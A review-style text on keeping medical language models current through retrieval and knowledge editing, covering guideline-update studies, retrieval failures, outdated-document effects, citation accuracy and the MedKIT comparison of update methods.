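In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the model inserts a marker for the guideline section that supports its advice. The instructions require the answer to be complete without the markers, so that a citation can't replace the advice. For a nine-year-old with narcolepsy who weighs 30 kg and has no complicating illness, a good answer would give 4.45 mg of pitolisant a day in the first week, 8.9 mg in the second and 17.8 mg from the third. It would cite section 2.3 of the February 2026 label, where a doctor could check all three doses.

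*ClinicBot* (2026), a diabetes system, also ranks the parts of a guideline by clinical priority, because an ordinary search gives a formal recommendation no more weight than the discussion around it.

Models don't always cite the text they were given. Vollmer and colleagues automatically checked whether citations matched the retrieved text. GPT-5 scored 89% and Qwen3 scored 51%.

### Replacing the old label

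When the FDA approved pitolisant for children with cataplexy in February 2026, a hospital with such a system had to delete the passages of the previous label, *WAKIX (pitolisant) tablets, for oral use* (2024), then split and index the new one. Radke's team reports that its collection can be updated within minutes. The model doesn't change, and the next person to ask about cataplexy in an eight-year-old can get an answer based on the new approval. If the new file is faulty, the hospital can restore the old one.

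The new label also brings the age limit and all the doses at once, whereas knowledge editing would need a separate change for each.

Deleting the old label matters as much as adding the new one. The two versions share so much wording that a search would probably rank them close together, and the model would have to select the one that applies. A hospital that needs the old label to interpret old records could keep it in a separate, dated archive. Someone has to notice that the label has changed before any of this can happen.

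### Five hepatitis B cases

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a new guideline on chronic hepatitis B on 29 March 2024, replacing one from 2015. On 3 and 4 April, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues gave five invented cases to GPT-4, which almost certainly hadn't been trained on the new text (*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, 2025). They had written each case so that the answer under the new guideline differed from the answer under the old one.

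One patient is a 14-year-old girl with significant scarring of the liver but no cirrhosis. The 2024 guideline recommends treating her, while the 2015 recommendation covered only adults with cirrhosis. Another is a 36-year-old man with raised liver enzymes and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood, which is above the new treatment threshold of 2,000 but below the old one of 20,000. The other cases concern preventing transmission from mother to child where viral tests aren't available, choosing a drug for a man with osteoporosis and weak kidneys, and using a rapid test when no laboratory test is available.

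GPT-4 answered each case twice, first from its training alone and then with the complete new 2024 guideline attached as a PDF. Seven physicians judged every answer. They found agreement with the guideline in 51% of judgments (18 of 35) without the PDF and 91% (32 of 35) with it. Clarity ratings also rose from 1.86 to 2.86 on a three-point scale.

This is good evidence that a model can follow a new guideline that contradicts what it learned, but it comes from only five cases. The physicians often disagreed about whether an answer matched the guideline. GPT-4 also gave its second answer in the same chat as its first, so the first could have influenced the second. The 51% doesn't mean that GPT-4 had learned half of the changes, because a model can get the right answer about whether to treat the girl by guessing "yes", and entecavir, one of the drugs recommended for the man with osteoporosis,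 was already in the 2015 guideline.

The team also made the search easy by attaching the one document that contained the answer, so GPT-4 never had to choose between guidelines.

### Finding the answer in larger collections

Three other studies also tested the search, though none was designed around changed recommendations. They measured whether retrieval gives a model access to a guideline, which is also necessary for updating the model's knowledge.

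Vach and colleagues wrote 85 questions about their two neurovascular guidelines. Two specialists, who didn't know which model had written which answer, rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong. GPT-4o mini got 20.0% correct without retrieval and 57.6% with five retrieved passages, while its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models, at 70.6% correct and 10.6% wrong.

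The team then looked for the cause of each of the 50 wrong answers that the four models had given with retrieval. In 40 cases the search had failed to supply the information needed, in eight the model had misread good passages, and in two the question was badly phrased. A better model would therefore have prevented few of these errors. A single author classified them, but the pattern was similar for all four models.

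In the cardiology study, Radke and colleagues tested their system on 306 multiple-choice questions from a commercial course for the European cardiology exam. It answered 73.5% correctly, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 44.0% for GPT-3.5. It gained most on topics such as endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, where it scored 86% and GPT-4 scored 57%, but only 14 questions covered that topic. On heart failure it was no better than GPT-4. Retrieval may not account for the whole 11-point gain over GPT-4, because the team also gave its own system a prompt that led it through each question step by step.

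The oral cancer study has the best design of the three, because Vollmer and colleagues tested each of five models with and without retrieval. They wrote 50 questions from the 2021 German guideline. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the answers with a key taken from the guideline, without being told which ones had used retrieval. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged answers with false or invented content:

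| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | False content without retrieval | False content with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |

With retrieval, the models were almost equally accurate. The gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance, but false content became much rarer in every model's answers. False content also fell from 32% to 1% on 25 further questions about the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a guideline on jaw damage caused by bone-strengthening drugs.

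Three surgeons also rated the answers. The team removed all citations to hide which answers had used retrieval, but when asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time, so their ratings may reflect what they expected of retrieval. The LLM judge's scores may reflect some of the surgeons' preferences, since the team had validated it against the same surgeons. A preference for long answers doesn't explain the judge's scores, because retrieval cut the average length from 484 words to 264.

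### A whole guideline or selected passages

If most errors come from the search, one remedy is to skip it and put the whole guideline in the prompt, as in the hepatitis B study, so that the model receives every condition and exception. The 178 Brazilian guidelines that Abonizio and colleagues used for further training average about 30,000 tokens each, and GPT-4o accepts 128,000 tokens, so only about four would fit at once. A program would still have to pick the right ones.

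More text also makes the relevant part easier to miss. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that models consistently did better with condensed excerpts than with full guidelines, even when they had the right guideline. A full guideline covers many groups of patients, degrees of severity and stages of treatment, and the parts that didn't apply distracted smaller models in particular. Raising the limit above three guidelines had a similar drawback, because the extra competing guidelines largely offset the extra relevant ones.

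Selected passages are the better choice when the search is good. Vollmer and colleagues tested the ideal case by giving DeepSeek the right section for each question. It scored 4.96 out of 5 with no false content, compared with 4.44 when it relied on the search. A reasonable compromise is to search short passages but give the model the complete section around each one. Another is to let the model choose sections from a list of summaries, as *Verifiable by Construction* does. Its instructions allow one to three sections for a simple question and up to six for one that spans several topics.

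### A fixed collection or the open web

A fixed collection contains only documents its owners have approved. They can remove superseded guidelines, and they know which version an answer came from. Open web search can find a drug approval on the day it is announced, without anyone having to add documents, but it also finds old pages that still give a drug's previous age limit.

Li and Zhu compared retrieval from a medical collection with web search, using GPT-3.5. The model answered 68.5% of questions about research findings correctly with the collection and 60.2% with web search. On medical exam questions, the scores were almost equal, at 67.0% and 66.3%. The research questions come from published papers, which gives a collection built from PubMed an advantage. Neither set of questions tests recent changes, where the web should be most useful. For questions about treatment, a hospital could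 search its approved collection first, use the web only when that finds nothing, and show the doctor the date and publisher of each page.

### One search or several

All the systems in the three guideline studies search once before the model answers. In Radke's, a model first writes several related questions, and the program searches for those as well. In agentic retrieval, the model uses the first results to choose its next search. For the child with kidney disease, the first results might give the ordinary pitolisant dose and show that the label has a separate section on impaired kidneys, which the model could then search for.

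Running several searches should help most when the first description of a patient is vague, because symptoms that fit many diseases don't point to one guideline. Extra searches also take longer and bring in more documents that may disagree. The measured benefit on current guidelines is small so far, at most six percentage points in the tests by Guan and colleagues. For a question about a single drug or guideline, one good search is the sensible default.

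### Tools that doctors use

The AI tools available to doctors in late 2026, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate's, get current information mainly through retrieval. General chat services can search the web or use files that a customer uploads. Vollmer and colleagues uploaded the 156-page oral cancer guideline to a Custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a customer can configure, and switched off its web search. They also tested ConsensusGPT, which searches scientific papers. The two had similar accuracy in a first round of ratings, but the Custom GPT cited the guideline in 89% of its answers and ConsensusGPT in 23%.

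A hospital that uses a commercial service may not be able to find out how its search works. OpenAI, for example, does not disclose how a Custom GPT selects passages from an uploaded file. Vollmer's team built its own search from freely available parts and connected it to GPT-5. This system scored 4.48 for accuracy and the Custom GPT scored 4.58, a difference that could be due to chance. The team's system also records every passage it sends to the model. If it recommended the wrong dose of pitolisant for a child, the hospital could see whether the search had supplied the old label, missed the section on kidney disease, or found the right text, which the model then misinterpreted.

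## Why does retrieved evidence sometimes fail to improve the answer?

Retrieval helps only if the search finds text that answers the question and the model then uses it well, and in medicine both steps often fail. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), an expert evaluation, found that only 21.8% of the passages from a typical search were relevant. GPT-4o gave fewer fully factual answers with those passages than without them. But most of the questions concerned established medicine, which a strong model already knows. When a fact has changed since the model's training, even a mediocre search can help a great deal, as long as it doesn't return outdated information.

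### Following 200 questions through the system

Kim and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online platform and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they listed the facts that an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in all. They used an embedding search to retrieve passages from a collection that combined PubMed, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered every question twice, once with the 16 top-ranked passages and once without any. Eighteen annotators, half medical students and half residents or fellows, made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers.

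A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least part of one required fact. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported 40.7% of the required facts (53.6% for the patients' questions and 27.8% for the exam questions). Evidence for exam questions is harder to find because the questions often describe symptoms without naming the disease.

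A Google study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, found a similar pattern. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five guidelines by title, it included the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of questions about an unknown diagnosis. Evidence for questions about a named drug, such as pitolisant, should therefore be relatively easy to find.

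In the Yale evaluation, the models also made poor use of the passages the search retrieved. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant.

With retrieval, the share of answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop was 12 answers out of 200 and could be partly chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately about what was factual. Measured by individual statements, factuality fell by less than two points for both models. These results are better evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help than that it did serious harm.

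The annotators also checked how many of the required facts each answer included, giving half credit for partial coverage. The table separates these facts by what happened to the supporting passage:

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
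| Not found | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

When the search missed the evidence, both models left out facts that they had stated without retrieved passages. The passages seem to have led them to write about other material instead. In one case, a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included material from them in its answer. In another, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety.

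### Better queries and a filter

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both weaknesses. To improve the search, the model first answers the question unaided, and the program uses that answer and its reasoning as the search text. When a question lists symptoms, the search text then names a likely disease. To remove irrelevant passages, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 of the annotators' relevance judgments. This filter reads the 256 top-ranked passages and gives the model the best of those it accepts. If it accepts none, the model answers without retrieved passages.

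The team tested the repaired system on 2,374 new questions from five collections of medical exam questions. The table shows average accuracy:

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
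| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The repairs beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models, but the two strongest models still did best without retrieval. The pattern was the same on 1,278 published cases from the JAMA medical journals. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the repairs raised it to 84.4%. Llama 3.1 8B gained five points over its score without retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what these collections contain, so the passages add little and can still mislead.

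With the repaired system, Llama 3.1 8B ranked a documented diagnosis first in 54.7% of 2,019 real dermatology consultations, an increase of 10.5 points. Dermatologists also reviewed 40 of these cases without knowing which system produced each list of diagnoses. Each version of the system, including the one without retrieval, missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40.

The repaired search still made many errors. In a closer check of 27 JAMA cases, 36.3% of the passages Llama cited were irrelevant. The search found nothing relevant in six cases, compared with five before the repair. One case concerned a child with ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection. The model first guessed parvovirus, so the program searched for that and missed the evidence for the right diagnosis.

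The same weakness could affect updates. A model that learned pitolisant is only for adults would write that into its search text, making the text more similar to the old label than to the new one. The evaluation didn't test changed recommendations, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

### Facts the model knows and facts it doesn't

Kim and colleagues point out that tests like theirs rarely cover recently updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, which are the main reasons for using retrieval in medicine. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Let r be the chance that the search finds the evidence, a the model's accuracy when it does, and d its accuracy when wrong passages distract it. Then

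accuracy with retrieval = r · a + (1 − r) · d

Suppose the search finds the right evidence 60% of the time, and the model answers correctly in 90% of those cases. In the other 40%, the search returns irrelevant text that can mislead the model. If the fact was in the training data, the model might be right 75% of the time without retrieval and 50% of the time when given irrelevant text. Retrieval then gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, slightly worse than no retrieval. If the fact is newer than the training data, the model might be right 20% of the time without retrieval and 15% of the time when given irrelevant text. The same search then gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 60%, three times the accuracy without retrieval.

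Retrieval improves accuracy when the search's success rate, r, is greater than (b − d)/(a − d), where b is the model's accuracy without retrieval. In this example, the search has to succeed more than 62.5% of the time for the known fact, but the threshold for the new one is below 7%.

The best repair also depends on the kind of fact. A perfect filter would let the model answer without the retrieved text whenever the search failed. That would raise accuracy on the known fact from 74% to 84%, but on the new fact only from 60% to 62%. For the new fact, improving the search would help more, since finding the evidence 80% of the time would raise accuracy to 75%.

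In the Google study, researchers compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, and wrote 630 patient scenarios about advice that had changed. Across seven Gemini models, web search raised agreement with the new advice by an average of 4.6 percentage points, from 70.9%. On 3,200 general scenarios, it added only 0.8 points. The search tools that Guan and colleagues tested likewise added at most six points on current guidelines.

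Agreement rose by 15 points when the Google researchers gave the models the revised guidance directly, but by less than a third as much when the models used web search. The researchers suggest that a single search can miss recent revisions or return older sources that compete with them.

### When the search returns the old version

The calculation treats every failed search alike, but an outdated passage can do more harm than an irrelevant one because it contains a plausible wrong answer. BM25 and cosine similarity don't measure whether a passage is still valid. The 2024 and 2026 pitolisant labels would both rank high for a question about a nine-year-old with cataplexy, although the 2024 label lists cataplexy as an indication only for adults.

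Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often one outdated text makes a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 87 of them in medicine. For each medical question that a model answered correctly unaided, they added a short statement of the old recommendation and its year to the prompt. This overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model already knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

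Larger models were no more likely to keep their correct answers. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 70B changed 58 of its 64 correct medical answers. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct answers.

The results with the instruction partly measure how well the models follow prompts. But real medical systems use similar instructions, such as the cardiology system by Radke and colleagues, which instructed the model to answer only from the retrieved passages. Such an instruction works well when the passages are current. Ahmed and colleagues found that up-to-date statements corrected 97 to 100% of the models' wrong medical answers. But the instruction also makes the model more dependent on the search finding the right version. The statements in the test were only a sentence long, though, and a full guideline might contain more clues that it is out of date.

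Giving the models dates did little to solve the problem. For 50 of the changes, the team kept the old text and the question the same and varied only the stated date of the question. A model that used the dates correctly would give the old answer for dates before the change and the new answer for dates after it. Qwen2.5 72B gave the old answer only 12 percentage points less often for dates after the change, and Llama 3.1 70B only 14 points less often.

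The same two models did far better when the prompt included the date the old advice stopped applying. Qwen switched answers correctly in all 50 cases. Llama did so in 47 when the date appeared in a sentence and in all 50 when it appeared in a small table. The smaller versions of both models improved much less. So for a large model, a note that a label applied until February 2026 is much more useful than the label's publication date.

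Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep outdated text out of the prompt by reranking documents by date as well as relevance. In tests on medicine and law, with one current and two outdated documents to choose from, the reranker reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move an outdated document to the top.

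Even when publication dates are correct, a reranker that relies on them can choose the wrong document, because an article from 2026 may repeat an outdated age limit and a guideline from 2019 may still be in force. Labeling documents with the period in which they are valid is therefore more promising, but someone has to record that period for every document.

### When the model keeps its old answer

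A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between retrieved text and what the model learned in training, or between two retrieved texts. A model can handle such a conflict badly by following an incorrect text or by relying on incorrect information from its training.

Earlier studies disagree about which error is more common. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of this research, describes some studies in which models relied too much on memory and others in which they mostly followed the text. One study it covers may explain the difference. Models readily accepted a coherent text when it was the only evidence, but when given texts on both sides, they favoured the one that agreed with what they had learned.

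This is another reason to delete the old pitolisant label from the knowledge base. If the search returns both versions, the model may favor the old one because it matches what the model learned in training.

The survey lists several other remedies. Developers can train a model on texts with substituted facts so that it relies less on memory. They can add a component that declines to answer when it detects a conflict. They can also instruct the model to point out the conflicting passages and give a separate answer for each. These methods come from research on general questions, so their value for clinical updates is uncertain.

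Models seem to have little trouble abandoning a wrong answer when they receive a single current text. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a current statement corrected all 32 of Qwen2.5 72B's wrong medical answers and all 23 of Llama 3.1 70B's. In the Google study, models given the complete revised guidance still departed from it in about 14% of scenarios. The researchers attribute such errors partly to the difficulty of finding the rule that applies to one patient in a long document.

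### Sources that disagree

Two documents can contradict each other even when both are current. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a study in which a quarter of unambiguous general questions brought up contradictory evidence. It also cites work showing that leading models often ignore such contradictions and answer too confidently.

Some medical advice differs by country. The Google researchers wrote 731 pairs of scenarios in which the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice* give different advice. Without any documents, the models agreed with the US advice 11.1 percentage points more often than with the international advice. Giving them the wrong edition made their answers worse on both the US and the international scenarios. Web search raised agreement with the international advice by 4.2 points, while the international edition raised it by 18.9. A hospital can get much of this benefit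 by recording which country each document applies to and searching only those for its own country.

Retrieved sources can also contradict one another, as official guidelines on ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome) do. *ARCagent* (2026), which presents a system for answering questions about the condition, argues that a knowledge base should keep every guideline, including superseded versions, and that the system should tell the user where they disagree.

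That advice is reasonable when experts are still divided, because a doctor needs to know there is more than one view. But the results from Ahmed and colleagues are a reason for caution when a drug label has been replaced. A system that keeps old versions should at least state when each one stopped applying.

### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the findings reliable, for example because of fraud or a serious error. The text usually remains available and still matches the same searches.

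Models are poor at recognizing retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles from various fields. The models wrongly classified 82 to 88% of them as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. There were only 55 false alarms among 34,070 valid articles, so the models seem to answer "not retracted" almost regardless of the article.

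Thelwall tested the models offline and notes that a model could do better if it checked online. Software that compared every paper with a list of retractions before adding it to the knowledge base, and repeated the check regularly, would be more dependable and would not need a language model. Thelwall's test didn't measure how often retracted papers reach the prompts of medical systems, so the benefit of such a check is hard to estimate.

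### Citations that don't support the sentence

Citations are supposed to let a doctor catch all these errors. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that a reader has to check whether the source exists, supports the specific claim, and suits the patient and the decision.

Retrieval largely solves the problem of invented sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications. Citing from memory works much worse. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a PubMed number for every claim without searching. Only 15.3% of the 577 different numbers it gave led to a clinically relevant paper, and most of the others led to papers in unrelated fields. A doctor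 who checked only that the paper existed would miss the error.

A model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that their sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support.

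More recent results for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, are no better. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. One overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

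Agnoli and colleagues also found that an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. A model can state a correct fact from memory but cite a page that doesn't support it, or repeat an error from a page it cites.

One remedy is to make the model quote the exact words that support each claim. *Verifiable by Construction* tested 14 models this way on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. The table shows results for six of them, as a share of all their claims:

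| Model | Claim has an exact quote | Quotes fully support the claim | Supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models quoted the guideline accurately, but the quotes often supported only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quote included the dose and the purpose but not the starting time.

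In the second search, another model looked for the missing evidence in the sections that the first model had already read. It usually found it, so the stronger models had mostly based their claims on the guideline but quoted too little of it. The second search helped much less with the smallest models, which often gave no usable quote at all. Telling the models to support every point of a claim also helped most of them, but it didn't close the gap.

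Developers can also train a model to cite more faithfully. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning that rewards faithful citations as well as correct answers. In the paper's evaluation, physicians found that the cited evidence failed to support 5.2% of the sampled claims from the resulting model, compared with 29.9% for a version rewarded only for correct answers. The team deliberately included many suspicious claims in the sample, so the figures are better evidence that citations improved than of the actual error rates.

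An accurate quote can still come from an outdated source. If a system retrieved the 2019 pitolisant label, it could quote the restriction to adults word for word, and the citation would pass every automatic check.

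## Which method does best when all receive the same clinical updates?

Further training is the best way to make a model state a new medical fact. But in the most thorough comparison so far, neither training nor any other updating method helped models use new facts in open-ended answers. That comparison, *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 methods of giving five small models the same 283 results from cancer studies. The models improved on every kind of question only when the researchers put the right evidence in the prompt, and an ordinary keyword search found that evidence only about 40% of the time. In a separate test of whether models reject outdated advice, retrieval combined with training did best.

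### One study result, five questions

The updates come from HemOnc.org, a database whose curators record how cancer treatments compared in published studies. Each record lists two treatments, the disease, the stage of treatment, an outcome such as survival, and whether the first treatment was superior, inferior or no different. Thede and colleagues extracted 6,196 of these comparisons, published between 1960 and 2026, and linked each to the abstract of its study.

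One record concerns multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at a stage when doctors may give extra drugs to strengthen the effect of a second course of treatment. It compares observation, meaning no extra drugs, with a drug combination called ITd. The outcome is how long patients live without the cancer getting worse. Suppose the study found that patients under observation did worse. The model then faces five tests:

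| Test | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | How did observation compare with ITd? | Inferior |
| Reworded question | The same comparison in other words | Inferior |
| Reversed question | How did ITd compare with observation? | Superior |
| Open comparison | Compare the two treatments and summarize the evidence | Any answer that clearly favours ITd |
| Recommendation | Which treatment suits this stage of myeloma? | Any advice that doesn't favour observation over ITd |

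The recommendation question names neither treatment, so the model has to think of the comparison itself.

The 283 updates date from 2025 or later, so the models had probably not seen them in training. Thede and colleagues supplied the updates in order of publication, in 48 weekly batches of about six. The five models have 4 or 8 billion weights. Three are general (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1) and two are medical (MedGemma and Bio-Medical-Llama-3). Before any update, the models answered 35% of the original questions correctly, hardly better than guessing among three options.

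### What each method gained

SEEKR, O-LoRA and LoRA-Merge all continue the model's training with low-rank adapters, and SEEKR also replays earlier updates. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit the weights. GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE attach a memory to the model, and IKE adds stored updates to the prompt. The two search methods retrieve three documents from a collection that contains older studies as well as the new ones. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, averaged over the five models:

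| Method | Original | Reworded | Reversed | Open comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKR | +64 | +51 | +27 | −1 | 0 |
| O-LoRA | +63 | +50 | +25 | −2 | 0 |
| LoRA-Merge | +51 | +39 | +20 | −3 | −1 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
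| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
| Word search (BM25) | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Embedding search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thede and colleagues report average gains from further training of 49 points on the original questions, 36 on the reworded ones and 19 on the reversed ones. Averaging the results they list for each model gives higher figures of 59, 47 and 24 points, but the pattern is the same. Training taught the models to state the new result, and they kept part of the gain when the question was reversed, but they showed almost no gain on the open comparisons and recommendations.

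Asking the original question again is a poor test of an update. GRACE and IKE both gained about 50 points on that question but almost nothing when it was reworded.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with general facts from Wikidata, a public database, using two of the models and four of the methods. GRACE, MEMIT, MEMOIR and SEEKR raised scores on the original questions by 38 to 75 points, but none improved the models' answers to questions that combined several facts, so the problem isn't limited to cancer studies.

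### Damage to neighbouring facts

To test locality, the researchers asked about other cancers, usually from the same broad group. Scores on these questions fell by 27 points with MEMIT and 38 with AlphaEdit. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the models lost 36% of their original performance with MEMIT and 79% with AlphaEdit, compared with 4 to 5% with further training.

AlphaEdit held up much better in the medical exam test by Chen and colleagues, probably in part because that test stopped after 100 edits. In *MEMOIR*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B with general facts. Its locality score fell from 94% after 100 edits to 56% after 1,000 and zero after 7,000.

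In four of the five models, further training changed scores on neighbouring facts by less than two points. Bio-Medical-Llama-3, however, lost 21 to 31 points on these facts, depending on the training method, and 9 to 22 points on open comparisons. A hospital therefore can't assume that a training method that was safe for one model will be safe for another, even within the Llama family.

### How MEMOIR stores an update

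MEMOIR adds a second matrix of weights, W_m, beside the original matrix W₀ in one layer of the model. W_m starts at zero, so at first it changes nothing. For each update, MEMOIR finds the layer's most active inputs, shuffles their positions by a fixed rule, and trains only the columns of W_m at the resulting positions. In Llama 3 8B, each update uses 4,096 of the 14,336 columns.

The list of chosen columns also serves as a fingerprint of the question. When a user asks something, the software computes a fingerprint for the new question and looks for the stored one that overlaps with it most. If the overlap is large enough, the layer's output becomes

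W₀a + W_m(m ⊙ a)

Here a is the layer's input, and m is a list of ones and zeros that switches on only the matching update's columns. If no stored fingerprint is close enough, the output is W₀a, as in the original model. A reworded question tends to activate the same inputs, so MEMOIR usually matches it to the right update, which explains the method's good results on reworded questions.

Wang and colleagues reported little forgetting after 1,000 general updates in sequence, with Llama 3 8B still answering about 90% of the first 100 correctly. MedKIT reported much more forgetting. MEMOIR's gain, averaged over the original, reworded and reversed questions, was 47 points just after an update but only 17 points on earlier updates.

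The likely cause is that the cancer questions resemble one another. MEMOIR makes each question's fingerprint by averaging activity over the whole prompt, and MedKIT's questions share the same instructions and sentence structure and many drug names. Their fingerprints therefore probably overlap much more than those of unrelated general questions. A new update is then more likely to overwrite an old one, and a question is more likely to match the wrong entry.

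Further training also helped less with earlier updates than with new ones. SEEKR's gain fell from 51 points on new updates to 30 on earlier ones, O-LoRA's from 49 to 21, and LoRA-Merge's from 39 to 16. The models still did better on the earlier updates than before any training, so they had forgotten only part of what they learned. SEEKR probably kept the most because it replays earlier updates, although replaying one study's result does little to help the model remember another's.

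MEMOIR, GRACE and WISE also made the models much slower. Answering all the test questions about one update took roughly 100 to 500 seconds with these three methods, compared with 2 to 10 seconds for most of the others. The three methods add memories that aren't supported by the fast software Thede and colleagues used to run the other methods, so better software could narrow the gap.

### Why search gained so little

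The 11-point gain from word search (BM25) is about what we would expect from how often it found the right abstract, which was for 40% of the original questions. Supplying the right abstract every time raised the models' scores by 28 points, and 40% of 28 is about 11.

The same calculation does not predict the result for the reworded questions. BM25 found the right abstract for 49% of them, and having the right abstract raised scores by 19 points, so retrieval should have added about nine. Instead, the score fell slightly. Thede and colleagues attribute the drop to the search's sensitivity to wording, but the search did better on the reworded questions than on the original ones. The drop must have another cause, and it is weaker evidence against retrieval than it first appears.

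For the recommendations, BM25 never found the right abstract and embedding search found it 3% of the time. A question that gives only the disease and the stage of treatment matches many studies. Searches succeeded far more often when the collection held only the new studies, which suggests that similar older studies were crowding out the right one.

Agentic retrieval found the evidence more often, but its answers were hardly better. In the failures the researchers read, the model had retrieved a different trial of similar drugs, overlooked the stage of the disease, or mixed up which treatment did better in the study.

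### What happens when the model receives the right evidence

Thede and colleagues then removed the search problem by putting the correct evidence in the prompt. In one version it was a plain statement of the result, such as "observation was inferior to ITd", and in the other it was the study's abstract. The table again shows changes in percentage points:

| Evidence in the prompt | Original | Reworded | Reversed | Open comparison | Recommendation |
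|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |
| Abstract | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |

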